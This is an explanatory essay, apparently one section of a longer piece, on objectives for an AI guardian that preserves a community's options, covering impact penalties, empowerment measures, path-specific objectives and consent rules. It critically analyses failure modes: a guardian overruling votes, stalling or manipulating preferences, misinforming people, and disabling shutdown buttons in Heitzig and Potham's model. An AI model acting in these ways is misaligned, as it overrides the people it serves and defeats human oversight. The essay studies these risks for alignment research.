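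Suppose the community would get a value of 10 from the library and none from ashes or money it can't spend. A guardian that has no task of its own and gives the community a weight of 1 loses 10 by freezing the account and gains about 10 by putting out the fire. It passes both halves of the test without needing a list of dangers. It also no longer counts the lost dam against the library, because the community was not going to build the dam.

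The experiments used a gridworld in which two agents each need the only key to a workshop. When the first agent gave the second a weight below about 0.011, it kept the key, scoring −24 and leaving the second agent with −123. A weight just above that was enough to make it return the key, which lowered its own score by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90. Above a weight of 1, it waited and let the second agent use the key first.

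Giving heavy weight to someone else's losses caused a different problem. In another scene, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the first agent walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, one trespass counts as a loss of 200, so the agent accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence. The fence protects the owner by taking away the third agent's choice to cross the garden, so that agent has to take the long way too.

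A guardian could also block the community's choice in order to benefit the residents. Suppose it estimates that the library is worth 6 to them and the dam 8. It then gains 2 by getting the dam built, even if the residents vote for the library. Better estimates would keep it from overruling them by mistake, but a well-informed guardian would still overrule them whenever they voted against their own interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could obtain the estimates by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They did not try to produce realistic estimates, and they note that different agents' rewards may not be on the same scale.

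One variant gives the agent no credit for raising other people's prospects above their starting level. This is closer to the idea of avoiding harm, but it can fail the fire half of the test. If the initial forecast already includes the lightning, the community's prospects start low, and the guardian gets no credit for saving the money.

### Rewarding people's control

Another way to avoid estimating what people want is to reward the agent for how much control those people have. A person's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that her actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later. *AvE* (2020) used this measure to train assistants that don't know their user's goal. If boxes block a hallway, for example, a robot could carry the user past them or move them aside. Moving them leaves the user as the main actor.

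The reserve shows why Krakovna and colleagues expected such an agent to interfere. Before the community spends its money, it can choose among four outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of control. Building the library leaves it with no control over the money. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss over time totals 200 bits.

A freeze wouldn't help the guardian, though, because a community that can't spend its money has no control over it either. This improves on reachability, which ignored who had control. The guardian's best outcome is a community that could build at any time and never does. It therefore has no reason to veto the library, but a strong reason to argue for waiting, raise doubts and propose one more consultation. It would put out the fire, since the fire would leave nothing to control.

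Many practical systems use effective empowerment, which measures how much information people's actions carry given how they actually behave. A community equally likely to keep the money or build the library has 1 bit. If it is 90% likely to build, it has about 0.47 bits, and once it has made up its mind, it has none. A guardian scored on this measure would lose little when a determined community built the library, but it would gain by keeping people undecided.

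*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses the connection between predictability and control to train coding assistants. When a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over the program, so the assistant should write them for her and stop where her choice matters. The method uses a language model to estimate how probable each continuation in existing programs is, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.

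Eighteen programmers tried the assistant and an untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. They rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but this could be due to chance.

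A guardian should stop at decision points, but this method finds them by looking for uncertainty, and a decision can belong to people even when their choice is easy to predict. The tasks were programming puzzles, in which a user can reject or delete a bad line. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that take an action automatically when the user would predictably take it. Such a guardian might start building the library before the community votes if it were 95% sure that people would vote for it. The assistant in the user study learned from continuations with a probability as low as about 6%. That threshold is harmless for a line of code but would be absurd for an irreplaceable bequest.

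### Helping one person at another's cost

In a community, one person's choices can also limit another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user. After training, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

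| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others, it left the bystander walled into a corner because letting the bystander out did not help the user.

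In the last row, an assistant that could freeze people rarely gained by doing so. Yang and colleagues suspect that this favourable result for empowerment comes from how they calculated the user's control. They assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant expected those movements instead of treating them as interference. An assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might freeze people more often.

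Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant rewarded for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. The experimenters weighted both people equally and noted that nothing in the problem determines the right weights. Somebody also has to choose weights in the reserve, where a vote for the library takes the dam from those who wanted it.

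### Counting the goals people can reach

The most developed proposal of this kind replaces information with goals. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that a machine should maximise people's power to attain a wide range of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from axioms. For each person h and each possible goal g, the machine estimates C, the discounted probability that she would attain g if she wanted to, given how everyone else and the machine itself will act. Her power in bits is

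I<sub>h</sub>(s) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>h</sub><sup>g</sup>(s)<sup>ζ</sup>

where ζ is greater than 1, and usually 2, so that one certain outcome is worth more than two coin tosses. Further formulas combine the results across people and over time, with extra weight on those who have least power and on the periods when people have least.

Because C depends on the machine's conduct, refusing an order reduces the score. If the guardian will carry out any order within one step, the community's power over the reserve is about 1.98 bits. If it will refuse every order to spend, the community can only keep the money, and its power is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the machine would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible act but would eventually obey, because people could not otherwise attain the goal that the act serves.

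They work out how often the machine should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake in 10% of her choices and the discount factor for her goals is 0.99. By their formula, she gets what she wants with a discounted probability of 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. One confirmation is best because further questions catch few extra mistakes and give her more chances to answer wrongly.

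That result assumes a machine that counts only people's power at the present moment. A guardian of humanity's future would also count their later power, so it would wait far longer to open the account. Suppose it announces the opening date, and the community will spend the money that day. Until then, the coming date gives the community some power, which grows as the date approaches. Once the money is spent, the community has no power over it. With discount factors of 0.99, ζ at 2 and the other three parameters at 1, a hand calculation from the published formulas gives the guardian its highest score if the account opens after 95 steps. If each step is a year, the account would open after nearly everyone who voted for the library had died.

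Switching the guardian off permanently is another irreversible choice, and the objective gives the guardian a reason to resist it. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the guardian usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because losing its help for good would reduce people's power. If people have come to rely on it heavily enough, it may disable the pause button too. It would also withhold a dangerous tool from someone it expected the tool to harm.

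Heitzig and Potham accept that such a machine might give people false beliefs about one another when that helped them coordinate. They consider it unclear whether this is undesirable, since the machine would do it only when it raised people's total power. The answer depends on whether power is good because people use it to run their own lives. If a machine gives a community more options by misinforming it, its members lose some control over their lives.

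The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. In the one experiment, a robot and a simulated person shared a small gridworld with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The gridworld contained nothing irreplaceable that either could use up, so the experiment didn't test that kind of choice.

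### Learning which outcomes people want

All these measures would work better if the guardian knew which goals people cared about. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the machine starts by treating all goals alike and gradually learns which ones people have. They left such learning out of their main proposal because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't fully reveal them.

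With enough learning, the relative reachability penalty can pass the test. Suppose the guardian has learned weights of 0.97 for Library, 0.02 for Dam, 0.01 for Kept and 0 for Burned. Letting the community build the library incurs a penalty of 3 over time, while the fire incurs 100. If the guardian loses 5 by imposing a freeze, it permits the library and still prevents the fire.

But if flooding then persuades the community that it needs a dam after all, building the dam incurs a penalty of 98. The same confidence that allowed the library now makes the guardian resist a change of mind. A guardian that relearned its weights after every vote would avoid this, but it would follow whatever the latest vote was, including a vote for war. Heitzig and Potham describe the speed of learning and unlearning as a setting that moves the machine between a pure empowerer and a pure assistant. No speed works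 for both the dam and the war, since in both cases people have recently changed what they want.

Learning also gives the guardian a reason to influence what people want. If it could convince the community that only keeping the money mattered, the weight on Kept would rise to 1, and the guardian would lose nothing by keeping the account full forever.

### Removing the reason to work through people's decisions

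In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim to design agents that have no reason to control "delicate" parts of the world, even if controlling them would help with the task. They call a part of the world delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately controlling it. People's political beliefs are an example.

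The method uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intention requires the same kind of path, so an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that doesn't affect its reward. The designer cuts the path by scoring each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

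In one test, an agent's goal is to get an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. A guardian built like this wouldn't start a panic to obtain emergency powers, but it would use those powers if a panic began.

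The table shows which actions a guardian tasked with keeping the reserve's options open would have a reason to take, depending on how much the designer marks as delicate.

| What counts as delicate | Talk voters out of the library | Freeze the account after the vote | Talk an arsonist out of it | Put out the arsonist's fire | Put out a lightning fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
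| People's decisions | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People's decisions and whatever they lead to | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If the designer marks only the decisions as delicate, the guardian doesn't try to change the voters' minds but still freezes the account, because the freeze affects the library without going through the vote. To protect the library, the designer must also cut the paths that run through the consequences of decisions. The guardian then has no reason to stop the arsonist's fire or a war either. The design in the last row passes the original test but fails the harder one.

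This design still improves on exempting human decisions, which gave an agent a reason to use people as scapegoats. A guardian that persuades the treasurer to sign for a fire engine gets no credit, because the calculation uses the decision she would have made anyway.

An AI with no motive to change something may still change it. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part stable if actions taken without a motive to change it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only when that holds. They tested the method on simulated recommendation systems whose users become more interested in the topics they see. It slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. People who live beside a powerful guardian may likewise come to want what it makes easy, even if it has no motive to change them.

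### Counting only losses that people did not accept

Whether people accepted a loss distinguishes the library from the arsonist's fire more directly than what caused the loss. A simple rule would measure the loss in each person's own options and average it over everyone affected, leaving out those who accepted the loss. If the whole community wants the library, the penalty is zero. The penalty would still apply to the lightning, which nobody accepted, to the arsonist's fire, which only she accepted, and to a war, which the people it would kill did not accept. The rule also has to cover the guardian's own actions. A freeze would receive a penalty of 75 because it takes three of the four outcomes away from people who did not agree to it.

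Suppose the vote is 60 to 40. The library incurs a penalty of 30 if the losing voters have not accepted the result, and a freeze incurs a penalty of 45 if the winning voters have not accepted it. The freeze has the higher penalty, so the guardian does not intervene, in effect counting the votes again. That works for a library, but the same rule also lets a majority close the only school that teaches in a minority's language.

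Rules that protect the worst-off person would help here. In Heitzig and Potham's work, a parameter ξ sets how strongly the machine favours people with little power. If k is no larger than 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1, no gain to k other people who each have one binary choice can make up for taking away someone's last binary choice. Protecting one person against 999 others requires a ξ of about 10, and at that setting a single objector whose last choice is at stake nearly has a veto.

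A designer could instead treat everyone who accepts the voting procedure as accepting its results. People often think of elections this way, and the library would then incur no penalty. But the guardian would have to judge whether the procedure was fair and whether the minority ever agreed to it.

Future people can't accept a decision made now. Suppose newcomers who had no vote replace 1% of the community each year and aren't bound by the acceptance of the people they replace. Even a unanimous vote for the library then incurs a penalty of about 37, half of the original 75. The newcomers did not accept a frozen account either, so the guardian still does better by standing aside. If the guardian ignored the losses from its own freeze, it would block every lasting decision on behalf of people who do not exist yet. A trustee could accept decisions for them, but whoever appointed the trustee would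 have much of the guardian's power.

People may also accept a loss they don't understand. If the residents vote for the dam before anyone tells them it will flood the lower farms, their vote is poor evidence that the farmers accept the flood. A guardian that disregards uninformed votes has to decide what people needed to know, and people lack some relevant fact in almost every decision. But counting every vote would give the guardian a reason to withhold information when a vote is going its way. A path-specific objective that marks people's acceptance as delicate would remove that reason, so consent tests and path-specific objectives may work better together than either does alone.

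### Warnings and fixed delays

A designer who doubts that any score will capture these distinctions can limit the guardian's powers instead. The guardian could fight fires that nobody chose. For human decisions, it could only issue a warning or impose one short delay before the decision took effect, so it could briefly postpone the community's library but not block it.

The delay helps when something can change in the meantime. If a person gives a mistaken order one time in ten, and her mistakes are independent, she will give and then confirm a mistaken order only one time in a hundred. A community's mistakes are less likely to be independent. Residents who believed a false survey in March will probably still believe it in April unless someone uses the time to check it. A warning about what to check could therefore help more than the delay.

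The guardian can only delay a deliberate disaster. It could hold off the arsonist for a day while her neighbours or the police stopped her, which leaves the judgement about her plans to people. It could not prevent a war that a government still wanted a month later. The same rule would delay a town that had to defend itself at once, or a founder who would not live to see her library. The community would need a way to waive the delay, and an aggressive government would probably use it too.

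The clock on the delay has to run without the guardian's involvement, and people have to decide whether an amendment to the plans counts as a new decision. Otherwise the guardian could renew the delay. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to commit to rules for its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. But it would choose the rule that maximises its own score, which in the earlier calculation meant a wait of 95 steps, so the designer or the community has to set the length of the delay.

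Developers' written rules for current language models come closest to this last design. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks a model working on its own to take special care before destructive actions and to consider pausing for human confirmation. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its editions from September 2025, has similar instructions to limit side effects and to check before taking actions that are hard to undo. This caution applies mainly to the model's own actions. When users make choices, both documents generally call for the model to raise concerns and then respect the decision. Anthropic's constitution also lists irreversibility among the factors that make a harm more serious when the model decides whether to help. A model following these rules could decline to draw up a plan it considered dangerous, but it would have no general instruction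 to stop people from carrying out a choice merely because it is irreversible.
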